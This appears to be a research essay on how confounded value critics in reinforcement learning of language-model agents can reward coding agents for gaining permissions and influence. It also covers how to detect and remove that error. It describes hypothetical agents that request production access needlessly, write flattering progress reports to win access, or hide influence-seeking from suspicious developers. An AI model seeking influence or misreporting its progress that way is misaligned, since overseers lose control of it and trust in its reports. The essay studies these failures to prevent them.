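Recent work on language models gives some idea of how much critic error developers allow to reach the policy update. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) develops a training recipe, BPCO, by changing one component at a time. The first test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so sound training should have brought the reward close to its maximum. Standard PPO collapsed even at λ = 1. A variant that limits the absolute change in each token's probability was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at 0.99.

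At that stage, λ affected both the policy's advantages and the critic's training targets, so lowering it let the critic's errors into both. Qi and colleagues then set λ to 0.99 as a stress test. They restored stability by limiting the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. Training the critic on complete returns further improved stability and speed. They also stopped normalising advantages, which means subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. This common practice magnifies small errors when a policy is nearly optimal and its real advantages are small.

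None of these repairs would remove a confounded influence error. The predictions 0.78 and 0.42 already lie between 0 and 1, and both are averages of complete returns. Leaving advantages unnormalised would avoid magnifying the spurious credit but wouldn't change its sign. If anything, the repairs could make the problem harder to notice. Qi and colleagues knew something was wrong because training collapsed, whereas a moderate, steady error attached to permissions might not cause a collapse.

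One of their diagnostics was misleading too. Before they changed the critic's targets, its predictions explained almost all the variation in them, but policy training remained unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so matching them was easy.

For the final recipe, Qi and colleagues adjusted λ to the length L of each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The constant α determines how much weight the real outcome has in the first action's advantage. For any long response, this weight is approximately e^(−1/α). In a small test, a fixed λ of 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked early and then fell. With a λ of 1, the model avoided this decline but learned more slowly. Setting α to 0.4 gave the best compromise. The full recipe matched or beat a group-based method on larger sets of mathematics problems while sampling one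 response per problem.

Length adjustment stops the outcome's weight from vanishing as jobs get longer, but it also means that a fixed share of the spurious credit survives. The table applies the formula to the worked example. Hou and colleagues set α to 1.5, and Wei and colleagues tested 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5.

| α | Weight of the outcome for the first action | Spurious credit, influence lasts the whole job | Spurious credit, influence lasts the second half |
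|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

At the setting that Qi and colleagues preferred, an agent that gained wide permissions at the start of a job would keep more than nine-tenths of the spurious credit, however long the job lasted. Their evidence comes from mathematics and from written answers graded against a rubric. An agent can't acquire lasting influence in those tasks, so the tests could not have revealed this problem. Some developers avoid the question by choosing λ = 1. *Le Critique* (2026), for example, uses that value in its main experiments.

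Wei and colleagues' 1,200 training runs show what critic error does to the direction of an update. They describe each method by two numbers. Alignment, c, is the cosine similarity between the method's average update and the true policy gradient, so a c of 1 means that the two point the same way. The noise scale, ν, measures how much individual estimates scatter. For a batch of B attempts,

expected similarity to the true gradient ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

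A larger batch shrinks the noise term, but the result can never exceed c. In the simulated running task HalfCheetah, Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts. Every critic-based estimate was less aligned with it than the group-based estimate, and the one that relied most on the critic lost more alignment as training went on. Lower noise usually made up for the critic-based estimates' poorer alignment, which explains why they did best in small batches.

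The training results fit this account. At α = 0.1, where the critic's predictions dominated, group comparison eventually overtook the critic-based method in six of seven settings and tied with it in the seventh. At α = 0.5 and 1.5, group comparison overtook it only in the three easiest control settings. In the other comparisons, the two methods tied at the largest batch size or the critic-based method stayed ahead.

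Spurious credit for influence is a bias of this kind, so collecting more jobs from more customers would leave it in place and make the policy move in the wrong direction more reliably. Removing the bias may do little harm to performance, at least in simple tasks. In the control tasks, training at λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of training with α at 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those episodes lasted at most 200 actions, though, and the noise that λ is meant to reduce grew with the length of the task.

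### Advantages and policy confounding

Suau explains mathematically why training on advantages reduces policy confounding. In the Key2Door grid, an agent that has learned the route nearly always has the key by the time it reaches the door, so it seems to need to know only its location.

Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the critic's representation keeps, here only the location. Suau proved that the advantage of a state and action equals

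(1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and Q̃ is the average return over the other states and actions that look the same to the critic. The first factor shrinks the advantage of common cases, which leaves rare ones with more weight. If the agent chooses well half the time, opening the door with the key has an advantage of 0.305, and trying to open it without the key has an advantage of −0.695. If it chooses well 90% of the time, the figures are 0.006 and −0.994. The raw action values are 1 and 0 throughout. A few failures without the key can therefore outweigh many routine successes and teach the policy to keep checking for it.

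The coding agent usually asks for production access after finding a fault, so the informative cases would be the rare jobs in which it had access but hadn't found the fault. Training on advantages would give those jobs extra weight.

Suau's theorem assumes that Q reflects the full state, as it does when training measures returns at least partly from complete rollouts. The theorem would not hold in its current form if a network with the same limited view also learned Q. Of the settings discussed here, only λ = 1 fully meets this assumption. With a lower λ, part of the return comes from a critic that can't distinguish rare cases from common ones. Normalising advantages also removed the benefit, which Suau suggests may be why PPO did badly in the earlier experiments on policy confounding.

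### When the outcome does not arrive in time

Setting λ to 1 keeps critic error out of the average update only if training waits for the outcome. If an episode is cut short after n steps, training usually uses the critic's last prediction in place of the missing reward. With γ at 1, the weights on the later errors then add up to 1 for any λ. An action that won permissions lasting up to the cut-off therefore gets the full 0.36 of spurious credit. If one episode in five is cut short, the average spurious credit at λ = 1 is about 0.07.

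Some methods cut episodes short on purpose. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research team, updates a policy on unfinished responses. Responses in its main experiment could run to 24,000 tokens, but the method updated the policy after every 8,000. For an unfinished response, the method assumes that the next state has the same value as the last one the critic assessed. The trained model scored 62% on a 2024 mathematics competition, and the method made training up to 2.5 times as efficient. The critic learned only from finished responses, which avoids one source of error but would not help if the finished jobs it learned from were already confounded.

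Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) found a reason to distrust the critic's prediction when an attempt is cut short. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, they trained an agent to operate apps on cloud-hosted Android phones, using eight tasks and a language model to judge success. When a system crash or similar fault interrupted an attempt, they either used the critic's prediction of the remaining reward or assumed there would be none. Assuming none led to faster learning and a higher final success rate.

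Zero is usually the wrong value for an interrupted job, but it helps with an influence error because it doesn't depend on permissions. If influence has no true effect, the missing reward is equally large with wide and narrow permissions, and the difference of 0.36 disappears. However, treating every interrupted job as a failure would discourage actions that make jobs run longer, including those that lead a customer to commission something more ambitious. The phone experiment also doesn't show what kind of critic error caused the trouble. The researchers had seen a randomly initialised critic ruin training in a separate test, so the cause could have been simple inaccuracy.

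Beechey and colleagues normally avoid the choice by updating only on completed attempts. They keep unfinished attempts in a buffer, and in their tests, using real final rewards helped more than the slightly older data hurt. Phone tasks take at most a few dozen steps, but a coding agent's projects may last months. If a developer waited for those projects to finish, the outcomes would come from much older versions of the agent, and the critic would again learn from a mixture of strong and weak versions. If the developer didn't wait, the policy update would rely on the critic for everything after the cut-off.

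### Critics that choose actions

Developers can also use a critic to choose the agent's next action, in which case λ offers no protection against the critic's errors. The policy proposes several actions, the critic predicts the return Q(s, a) that would follow each, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta et al., 2026) sets out this basic rule, which earlier researchers had applied to mathematics and software agents.

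A confounded critic would add the whole 0.36 to the score of any action it predicted would widen permissions. If the policy proposes such an action 5% of the time, at least one of eight independent proposals would be of this kind on about 34% of turns. The critic would select it unless another proposal was better by more than 0.36. The agent's behaviour would therefore change before any training. The agent would never try the rejected proposals, so its results wouldn't show whether they worked better. If developers later trained the policy to imitate the selected actions, the policy would learn the preference too.

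Bhandari and colleagues prove that choosing among proposals improves on the original policy if the chosen actions have a true advantage of at least zero, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. Actions that give up reward to gain useless influence have a negative true advantage, so a critic that picks them often enough would violate this condition. Their own system uses a stronger, general-purpose language model, rather than a trained critic, to pick from four or eight proposals at each turn, which raised accuracy on long command-line tasks by 5–10%. Since nobody trained that model on the agent's deployment returns, it can't have learned the confounded association from them, though it might favour influence for other reasons.

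### Updates without a critic

Group comparison doesn't use a critic, so it has no critic error. Attempts that gain useless permissions and succeed no more often than the others get no extra credit on average. If gaining the permissions lowers the chance of success, the update discourages gaining them. Besides needing repeated attempts, the method has the drawback of giving every action in an attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't identify which of several hundred steps made the difference.

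Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, removed the need for repeated attempts at the same task. They make one attempt at each task and subtract the average reward of the whole batch:

advantage = R − average R over the batch

This baseline is the same for easy and hard jobs, so it is cruder than a critic's prediction, but it doesn't depend on permissions. Jobs that start with wide permissions may still succeed more often, perhaps because the agent suits those clients. If they do, every action in them tends to get a positive advantage. A bonus shared by every action in a state cancels on average, as a critic's baseline error does.

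The method trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model stably for 6,000 updates and a 30-billion-parameter model for 1,450. In a direct comparison with equal numbers of attempts, it came within 0.5 percentage points of a group-based method on mathematics. To keep training stable, Hu and colleagues had to average the update within each attempt before averaging across attempts. Otherwise, long failed attempts dominated the update, and responses grew until 45% of them hit the length limit.

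A simple baseline isn't always enough, as Hou and colleagues found with their running average of recent rewards. Hu and colleagues tested their own simple baseline on mathematics, tool use and simulated household tasks, with batches of 128 attempts in the main comparisons. A developer whose agents finish only a few long projects a week would have a much noisier average to subtract, and would be more tempted to return to a critic with λ below 1.

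## Whether continued training corrects the association

Developers refit the critic as outcomes arrive, which could remove its error. A confounded critic credits actions that win influence, so the policy learns to win influence even on jobs it does badly. Those jobs still fail. As failures under wide permissions build up in the logs, wide permissions become a weaker predictor of success, and the next critic assigns them less value.

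The worked example shows how much the association could change. Initially, 80% of competent runs and 20% of weak ones had high influence. The table varies only these two percentages. Success rates stay at 90% for competent runs and 30% for weak ones, and influence has no true effect.

| Competent runs with high influence | Weak runs with high influence | Success with high influence | Success with low influence | Predicted gain |
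|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 50% | 67% | 47% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 90% | 58% | 70% | −0.12 |
| 95% | 50% | 69% | 35% | 0.34 |

The predicted gain falls from 0.36 to 0.20 when weak runs reach high influence half the time, and disappears when they reach it as often as competent runs. If they reached it more often, influence would predict failure and the critic would discourage acquiring it.

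In the last row, competent runs have also become better at gaining influence, and the error hardly shrinks. This case seems at least as likely, since an agent that is good at repairing servers may also be good at writing a persuasive request for access. The error also need not fade as influence becomes common. If 99% of competent runs and 90% of weak ones had high influence, the predicted gain would be 0.26, because narrow permissions would be rare and a strong sign of a weak agent.

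The correction also has a drawback, because the evidence for it consists of weak agents failing with wide permissions. Raising the share of weak runs with high influence from 20% to 80% increases these failures from 70 to 280 in every 1,000 runs, and some of them would happen on production servers.

### Why acting on a correlate breaks it

Goodhart's original law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four types. In the causal type, an intervention changes the relationship between a goal and its proxy. The intervention may act on a cause they share, on a step between them, or on the proxy itself.

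Winning permissions for their own sake intervenes on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which adds nothing to their learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it. If the teacher changes only some grades, the grades become less useful but still carry some information, as permissions do when the predicted gain has fallen to 0.20.

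*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same structure in a learned reward model. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the reward model may use length as a sign of quality. Optimising against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper gives this as an illustration and does not test it separately.

Goodhart's law is usually a warning to people who rely on a measure. But when developers keep refitting a critic, the collapse of the correlation between permissions and competence also corrects the critic, because the next version learns from data in which that correlation is gone.

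Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting by a measure from intervening on it. If the coding company picked whichever version had wider permissions, that choice would leave the link between permissions and competence intact. An agent that sets out to acquire permissions can break that link. Developers may find the difference hard to spot in advance. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that caution helps less against causal mistakes than against some other Goodhart effects, because causal structure is hard to infer.

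### When competence and influence rise together

Continued training can correct the critic only if weak runs gain influence while staying weak. Once the company withdraws an old version, that version's runs can't provide this evidence, because its logs no longer change. The evidence has to come from jobs that the current version does badly, or from a weaker model still in use, such as a cheaper one that the company trains with the same critic.

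Meanwhile, the rest of training makes the policy better at its work. Suppose three successive versions succeed on 60%, 70% and 80% of jobs, and spurious credit has trained them to acquire high influence in 20%, 50% and 80% of jobs. With equal numbers of jobs from each version, high-influence jobs succeed 74% of the time and the others 66%, so the critic predicts a gain of 0.08. If every version had high influence in half its jobs, the predicted gain would be zero.

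Pooling data from different versions confounds the critic, as it does when customers loosen permissions over time, but here the critic's own error causes the rise in influence. The association fades once competence levels off and the data no longer include the early versions. Until then, each refit can reinforce the error that the previous critic trained into the model, because the new data can appear to support it.

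### What slows or blocks the correction

Customers can sustain the association by sensibly withdrawing permissions after failures. Suppose agents are so persuasive that every job begun with narrow permissions ends with wide ones, whether or not it succeeds, and customers withdraw wide permissions whenever a job begun with them fails. The weak version fails more often, so it has wide permissions in 59% of its jobs, compared with 91% for the competent version. With equal numbers of jobs from each, the predicted gain is about 0.26. Getting better at winning permissions can't reduce this gain further, because both versions already win them at every opportunity.

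Late outcomes delay the correction. A weak agent that wins production access in January may not visibly fail until April. A company that updated its model every five hours, as Cursor can, would make more than 400 updates in those three months. Developers could avoid waiting by training the critic on its own predictions for later states, but this weakens the mechanism that the self-correction argument depends on.

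*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term "corrective feedback" for the process in which a learner that overvalues an action takes it more often, receives the true reward and lowers its estimate. This works in simple problems where the reward follows at once. With bootstrapping, visiting a state repeatedly won't correct an error inherited from the estimate for a later state.

Their example is a tree of seven states with rewards only at the ends of the branches. Every attempt passes through the root, but each end state is reached less often. The learner keeps updating the root's value towards estimates from further down the tree that are still wrong. Because its network treats some states as alike, a bad update to one state can also make another state's correct value wrong. In a family of larger problems, the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the depth of the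 tree. For the coding agent, the end states are the last stages of long jobs, where a weak agent's failure becomes clear.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in small test problems even when they gave the learner every possible transition, so lack of exploration was not the cause. Sparse, noisy or delayed rewards made learning worse. With a replay buffer, learning ended in poor solutions less often but could still be unstable. Their remedy gives more weight to transitions whose targets are likely to be accurate, and in difficult robot tasks it raised the final success rate by 50% over a standard method. Their analysis centres on Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best available actions, so it applies only loosely to a critic that evaluates the current policy. Training a critic on complete returns would avoid the problem, but that training would have to wait until April.

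Old data weaken the correction even after outcomes arrive. Suppose weak runs have moved from 20% to 80% high influence, which would remove the error from a critic trained only on new jobs. The predicted gain is still 0.20 if half the log predates the change, and about 0.33 if nine-tenths does. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a related problem, in which a reward model fitted to one policy's answers was inaccurate on the answers of the policy trained against it, and progress stalled early. Giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new policy's answers improved the final reward without new labels.

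Keeping old data is sometimes better than discarding it, though. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences, refitting a reward model and training a policy on it. They used small language models, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than the alternatives, including using only the latest round. The reward models improved from round to round, although some exploitable error remained after the fourth. Old data may suit a reward model better than a critic because a judgement between two answers stays valid whoever wrote them, whereas an old return includes the effects of later mistakes by the agent that earned it.

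Retiring weak versions can help or hurt, depending on whether their old jobs stay in the training data. If those jobs are removed, competence varies less in the data and the spurious gain shrinks. If they stay, the critic still learns from weak runs that mostly had narrow permissions, and the retired versions will never produce the failures under wide permissions that could outweigh those runs. Withdrawing a weak version as soon as it causes trouble therefore protects customers but also prevents the company from collecting evidence that would correct its critic.

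Some failures may never reach the log, because people tend to check an agent less once they trust it. Suppose weak and competent runs both have high influence 80% of the time, so the correction should be complete, but customers overlook half the failures under wide permissions. If they record those failures as successes, the predicted gain is 0.20. If those failures are missing from the data instead, it is 0.15.

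When failures are recorded as successes, influence actually raises recorded reward, so more data won't remove the gain. Setting λ to 1 won't remove it either, because the observed returns contain the same error. Removing it requires measuring outcomes more accurately.

A useful permission also keeps its value. If high influence raises every run's chance of success by 0.10, the predicted gain settles at 0.10 once weak and competent runs have high influence equally often. Continued training then removes the confounding but leaves a real incentive to gain influence.

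### Habits that outlast the error

If the refit succeeds and the predicted gain falls to zero, training discourages any influence-gaining action that reduces the chance of success. It does not discourage an action that leaves the chance of success unchanged, because the average advantage of that action is zero. A coding agent that had learned to ask for production access at the start of every job could keep asking long after the critic stopped predicting a gain from doing so.

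The habit of asking for access might weaken for other reasons. Developers often penalise a policy for moving too far from an earlier model, which would weaken the habit if that model seldom asked for access. But the penalty would help preserve the habit if it compared the policy with a recent version that already had it. Training on other skills may also disturb the habit, and random noise could as easily strengthen it as weaken it.

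A habit can also prevent the collection of evidence against it. If every agent always gained high influence, the success rate in high-influence jobs would fall to 60%, but there would be no new low-influence jobs. A critic that kept its old forecast of 0.42 for low-influence jobs would still predict a gain of 0.18 from high influence. The policy would also seldom try the alternative. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a habit present in 99% of jobs changes as slowly as one present in 1%. Even a slightly harmful habit could therefore take a long time to fade.

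The closest experimental evidence comes from Wolf and colleagues, who compared ways of starting each new round of policy training. Restarting from the original model was robust but limited how far optimisation could go. When they carried forward some or all of the previous round's training, policies often failed to recover from early exploitation of the reward model, even though later reward models were better. The experiment did not isolate habits that carry no penalty, so some of the damage may have had other causes. But it shows that correcting the learned reward does not necessarily correct a policy that has already trained on its errors. Developers who update a deployed agent several times a day are unlikely to restart it from the original model each time.

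### Whether a habit could become a motive

A habit of asking for production access is much narrower than a general drive to gain influence. The behavioral selection model mentioned earlier is one account of how motives might form. In this model, training strengthens a cognitive pattern (any computation inside an AI that affects what the AI does) when the pattern's actions lead to its own reinforcement.

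This model uses "influence" differently, to mean how strongly a cognitive pattern affects the AI's own behaviour, not power in the world. A researcher might measure it by removing the pattern and seeing how much the AI's action probabilities change. In this sense, a tendency to close brackets may have a great deal of influence over a coding agent with read-only access.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, uses the model to describe AIs that pursue their own reinforcement or something close to it. A reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode. An influence-seeker wants to keep shaping the AI's behaviour, even at the expense of reward. An influence-seeker might want wide permissions to help it do so, but it might forgo them if asking would make its developers suspicious.

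In the simplest version of the model, reward alone determines which patterns training strengthens. With a confounded critic, permissions also affect reinforcement independently of reward. At λ = 0.95, the flattering progress report gains net credit even though it lowers the chance of success, so training would favor a pattern that aims at permissions over one that aims at reward. Once the critic is correct, the same report loses credit, and training would favor the pattern that aims at reward. This extends the model, which does not cover critics.

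The broader the critic's error, the more general the resulting motive would probably be. Redwood Research suggests that training may favour patterns that apply in many situations, because it reinforces them more often. If the critic overvalued permissions, budgets and trust across many kinds of work, training might reinforce a general tendency to gain influence more than a habit of asking for one kind of access. If it overvalued only production access, a habit of seeking that access would be enough to earn the undeserved credit.

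A reader of the essay objected that a general goal has an advantage only if it makes the policy simpler to represent. An internal rule to seek some outcome may be more complex than the few habits it would replace. Another objection is to the argument that long-term goals are likely because a great many of them would lead an AI to behave well in training. The number of such goals is poor evidence without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. Both objections seem right, and no experiment on deployed agents settles how much they matter here.

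A motive might also outlast its original purpose. Redwood Research suggests that an AI may lose reasoning it never needs in training. An agent might first seek permissions because it expects them to lead to reward, then keep seeking them after it has lost that reasoning. The seeking could also fade unless the agent kept practising it, but an agent that sought permissions on every job without penalty would get plenty of practice.

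Continual learning complicates this. The model tries to predict which patterns will be in control once training is over, so one reader asked what happens if an AI keeps learning after deployment. The reply was to choose a particular time and trace every cause of a pattern's influence up to that point. For the coding agent, permission-seeking might earn credit in March and none in September. Whether it still shaped the agent's behaviour in September would depend on what had happened in between. The model's author concedes that the model is of little help when each update depends heavily on the patterns already present. A habit that is left over from an earlier critic and doesn't reduce reward is one such case.

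A motive may also persist through channels other than training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that an ambitious goal could arise in one running copy of an AI and spread to others through memory files, shared context or online learning. If an agent saved a note telling later agents to get production access first, refitting the critic would not delete the note. Redwood's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* therefore criticises companies for relying on tests made before deployment. These arguments are largely speculative and concern AIs that can reflect on their goals and pass them on, but they give a reason to test an agent repeatedly while it is learning in deployment.

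Developers who notice an unwanted motive will probably train against it, but Redwood Research warns that selecting against visible misbehaviour can leave motives that are harder to detect. Suppose the coding company penalised needless requests for access but left the critic's error in place. The requests would become rarer, but the critic would still give spurious credit to subtler ways of gaining access, such as the flattering report.

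### Selection without a critic

Influence-gaining behaviour can also spread when users decide which of a model's outputs are used in later training. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, simulated this kind of selection with a 4-billion-parameter model. In each generation, the model attempted 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains. A program, standing in for users, discarded the failed attempts, and the researchers fine-tuned the next generation on the successes, including those from earlier generations.

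After five generations, the model solved 196% more problems in two domains and 401% more in the third. Selection accounted for much of the improvement. On block-stacking problems, the fifth generation solved an average of 154 with selection and 79 without it, although the unselected training set was more than ten times as large. Fine-tuning a model on its own successes involves no value model. Corrêa and colleagues prove that it moves the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

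Fine-tuning on successful runs can still be confounded. Suppose the agents in the original worked example gain their influence during the recorded run. High-influence runs make up half of all runs but 390 of the 600 successes, or 65%. A model fine-tuned on those successes would learn to gain influence more often than the average agent did, although influence caused none of the successes. As with the critic, this bias comes entirely from mixing runs from different versions of the agent.

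This resembles choosing between whole models. When users prefer a competent agent, its incidental habits survive along with its competence. If weak runs come to have high influence as often as competent ones, high influence is no longer more common among successful runs, but selection still doesn't remove the habit of acquiring it.

A habit that makes work slower would fare worse. When Corrêa and colleagues had several valid solutions to a problem, they kept the one with the fewest steps, which would tend to remove needless requests for access. Real users may not apply this rule. Corrêa and colleagues warn that users' choices amount to an unwritten reward function, and biases in those choices could accumulate over generations.

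Influence could also increase how much data an agent contributes. If wide permissions let an agent take on twice as many jobs, high-influence runs would supply 79% of the successes in the worked example instead of 65%. Influence would then help spread the behaviour that gained it, even though it didn't make any single job more likely to succeed.

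## Telling a real effect from a spurious one, and removing the spurious part

Developers can't count on continued training to correct a critic, so they have reason to measure how much of its predicted gain from influence is real. The easiest place to start is with the logs they already hold. The coding company's logs record permissions and outcomes but omit much of what customers knew when they set the permissions. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or even impossible.

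### What logs alone can establish

Research on this question mostly concerns offline evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced. A typical hidden confounder is a doctor's private impression of a patient, which affects the treatment and predicts recovery. We can apply the results here by treating the customer's choice of permissions as the action and the agent's competence as the hidden confounder.

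Without any assumption about how customers choose, the logs give only bounds on the effect of influence. In the worked example, 390 of the 500 high-influence runs succeeded, and it is unknown how the other 500 would have done with high influence. If all 1,000 runs had high influence, the success rate would be between 0.39, if those other 500 all failed, and 0.89, if they all succeeded. The same reasoning puts the success rate with low influence for everyone between 0.21 and 0.71, so the effect of influence could be anything from −0.32 to 0.68. When reward is just success or failure, this range is always 1 wide and always includes zero, however many runs are logged.

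An assumption about the strength of the confounding narrows the range. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses a common one, which limits the confounding with a sensitivity parameter called Γ (gamma). Γ is the largest factor by which knowing the hidden confounder could change the odds someone assigns to an action. A Γ of 1 means the confounder has no effect on the choice. The table applies this assumption to the worked example.

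| Assumed limit on Γ | Smallest possible effect | Largest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 4 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| None | −0.32 | 0.68 |

The true value of Γ in the example is 4, because the odds of high influence are 4 to 1 for a competent run and 1 to 1 for all runs together. The range includes zero once Γ exceeds about 2.6. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an estimate with a wide range until new data have resolved the confounding. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a cautious rule of acting only when the lower bound passes a threshold. But the company can't determine Γ from the logs, so it would have to estimate it from what it knows about its customers. If most customers approve access by reflex, Γ is probably close to 1.

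Long jobs make the bounds worse. Kausik and colleagues construct two environments whose logs would look identical even with unlimited data, although the value of a new policy differs between them by an amount proportional to the number of steps. That result concerns a confounder that changes at random at every step, whereas an agent's competence lasts for the whole job. For persistent confounders, Kausik and colleagues show that fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that learns values by bootstrapping, can fail badly even if the logged actions didn't depend on the confounder. In their example, the true value grows linearly with the number of steps, but the estimate grows at most logarithmically.

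A confounder that stays fixed throughout a job can also be easier to deal with, because the whole job provides evidence about it. Kausik and colleagues group recorded trajectories that behave alike into clusters, evaluate the new policy within each cluster and average the results. With enough data, this gives the right answer if the trajectories are long, any two clusters behave differently somewhere that both often visit, and the data cover what the new policy would do. In a simulation of sepsis treatment that hid whether each patient had diabetes, the method clearly outperformed methods that ignored the confounder.

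The coding company already knows which version did each job, so it would need clustering only for causes it hadn't recorded, such as how well the agent suits a client. Every cluster would have to include jobs with wide permissions and jobs with narrow ones. The analysis also assumes that the confounder affects reward only through what happens next. Competence meets this condition if "the customer kept the work" counts as a state that brings the reward.

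Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings*, built a similar idea into an actor-critic method. They fit a model with a hidden variable that stays constant through each recorded sequence, and treat the observations as indirect evidence of it. They then predict an action's reward by averaging over the hidden variable's overall distribution, as the do-operator requires. The model recovered two clear groups in test data with one binary confounder. They acknowledge that it has no general guarantee of finding the true confounder, since different settings of the model may fit the same data equally well.

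Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, assume that nobody can recover the confounder. They train several world models that fit the logs, measure the disagreement between the models' estimates of an action's value, and subtract a penalty for it. More data doesn't reduce this kind of disagreement. In a test on records of over 33,000 intensive-care stays, they hid 14 facts about the patients that had influenced treatment. Their method scored 62.2 on an estimate of treatment success, against 59.3 for the standard method it builds on. With none of these facts hidden, their method scored 67.6 and the standard method 68.2, a difference within the margin of error.

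For the coding company, one model might attribute the whole 0.36 to permissions and another to competence. The penalty would then discourage the agent from seeking access even if access helped. The penalty would also work only if training happened to find both models. Pace and colleagues used only some of the models that fit the data, so agreement among those models would not prove that confounding was absent. They add that fitting several models may take a lot of computation for large problems.

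### Granting access at random

The direct test is to assign permissions at random and compare outcomes. Random assignment makes competence, client fit and task difficulty the same on average in both groups. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, the number of jobs needed in each group is approximately

15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the success rate. At a success rate near 60%, a 5-point effect takes about 1,500 jobs per group. An effect as large as the critic's predicted 0.36 would show up with about 30, so a small trial could expose a badly confounded critic. After 1,500 jobs per group, the margin of error would still be about 3.5 points in either direction.

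These numbers assume independent jobs. If the company assigned permissions to whole customers, it would need more jobs, because each customer's jobs tend to succeed or fail together. With 20 jobs per customer and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the requirement nearly doubles, to about 2,900 per group. Assigning permissions separately for each job avoids most of this increase, but an agent with a memory may carry something it learned with wide permissions into a job with narrow ones. Job-by-job assignment also measures only the benefit of access during that job. To measure the benefit of lasting influence, the company would have to keep each assignment in place for months.

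A company can't assign a customer's trust in an agent the way it can assign permissions, but it can randomly choose which customers see a prompt suggesting wider access. Suppose the prompt raises the share of jobs with wide permissions from 30% to 70% and the success rate by 2 percentage points. If the prompt affects success only through permissions and never makes a customer narrow them, wide permissions raise the success rate by 2 / 0.4 = 5 points in the jobs whose permissions the prompt changed. Detecting the 2-point difference would take over 9,000 jobs per group.

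The company also has to check outcomes equally carefully in both groups. If customers overlook failures by agents with wide permissions, the measured effect will partly reflect those missed failures. Only an independent review of the finished work would show whether the work itself had improved.

Assigning access at random can do harm. In the worked example, 110 of every 1,000 runs fail with high influence. Giving high influence to a random half of all runs would raise this to 200, because weak versions would get it more often. Lu and colleagues call randomised trials the gold standard but note that safety, law and ethics can rule them out. A safer design starts with jobs for which customers have already approved wide permissions and withholds those permissions from a random half. In the example, both halves would succeed 78% of the time, although the critic predicts 42% for the half without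 access. This design never gives an agent more access than a customer chose, but if access does help, some customers get worse work. It also provides little evidence about what access would do for agents that customers don't yet trust. For those agents, the company could randomise access to copies of a system, or randomise permissions that it can quickly reverse.

The logs remain useful alongside a trial. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes how an agent can learn what it can from confounded logs and then refine the result through experiments. The company could, for example, first test the permissions with the widest bounds.

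### Staggered changes as a natural experiment

A company that won't randomise permissions may still change them for different customers on different dates. Suppose it widens access for one group in March and another in June. Between February and April, success rises from 70% to 76% in the March group and from 62% to 67% in the group still waiting, perhaps because of a new version of the agent. Subtracting the waiting group's 5-point rise from the March group's 6-point rise gives an estimated effect of access of 1 point. Comparing the March group only with its own past would give an estimate of 6 points.

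This comparison removes fixed differences between the groups and any change that affects both equally. It assumes that without the wider access the two groups would have improved by the same amount. That assumption fails if customers choose their own dates and tend to widen access after the agent has started doing well for them, as people normally do when they come to trust someone. The assumption is more plausible if the company sets the dates for administrative reasons, and drawing the order by lot would make the rollout a randomised trial. If the benefit of access grows over time, customers who already have it are a misleading comparison group for those who get it in June.

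### Testing the critic by editing its input

A trial measures the true effect of influence. To measure the predicted gain, the company can take many recorded states, change only the features that show influence, and average the resulting change in the critic's prediction. It can then compare that average with the trial's estimate for the version now in training. An average change of 0.36 against a trial estimate near zero would mean that almost all of the predicted gain was spurious. If both were near 0.10, the predicted gain would be real.

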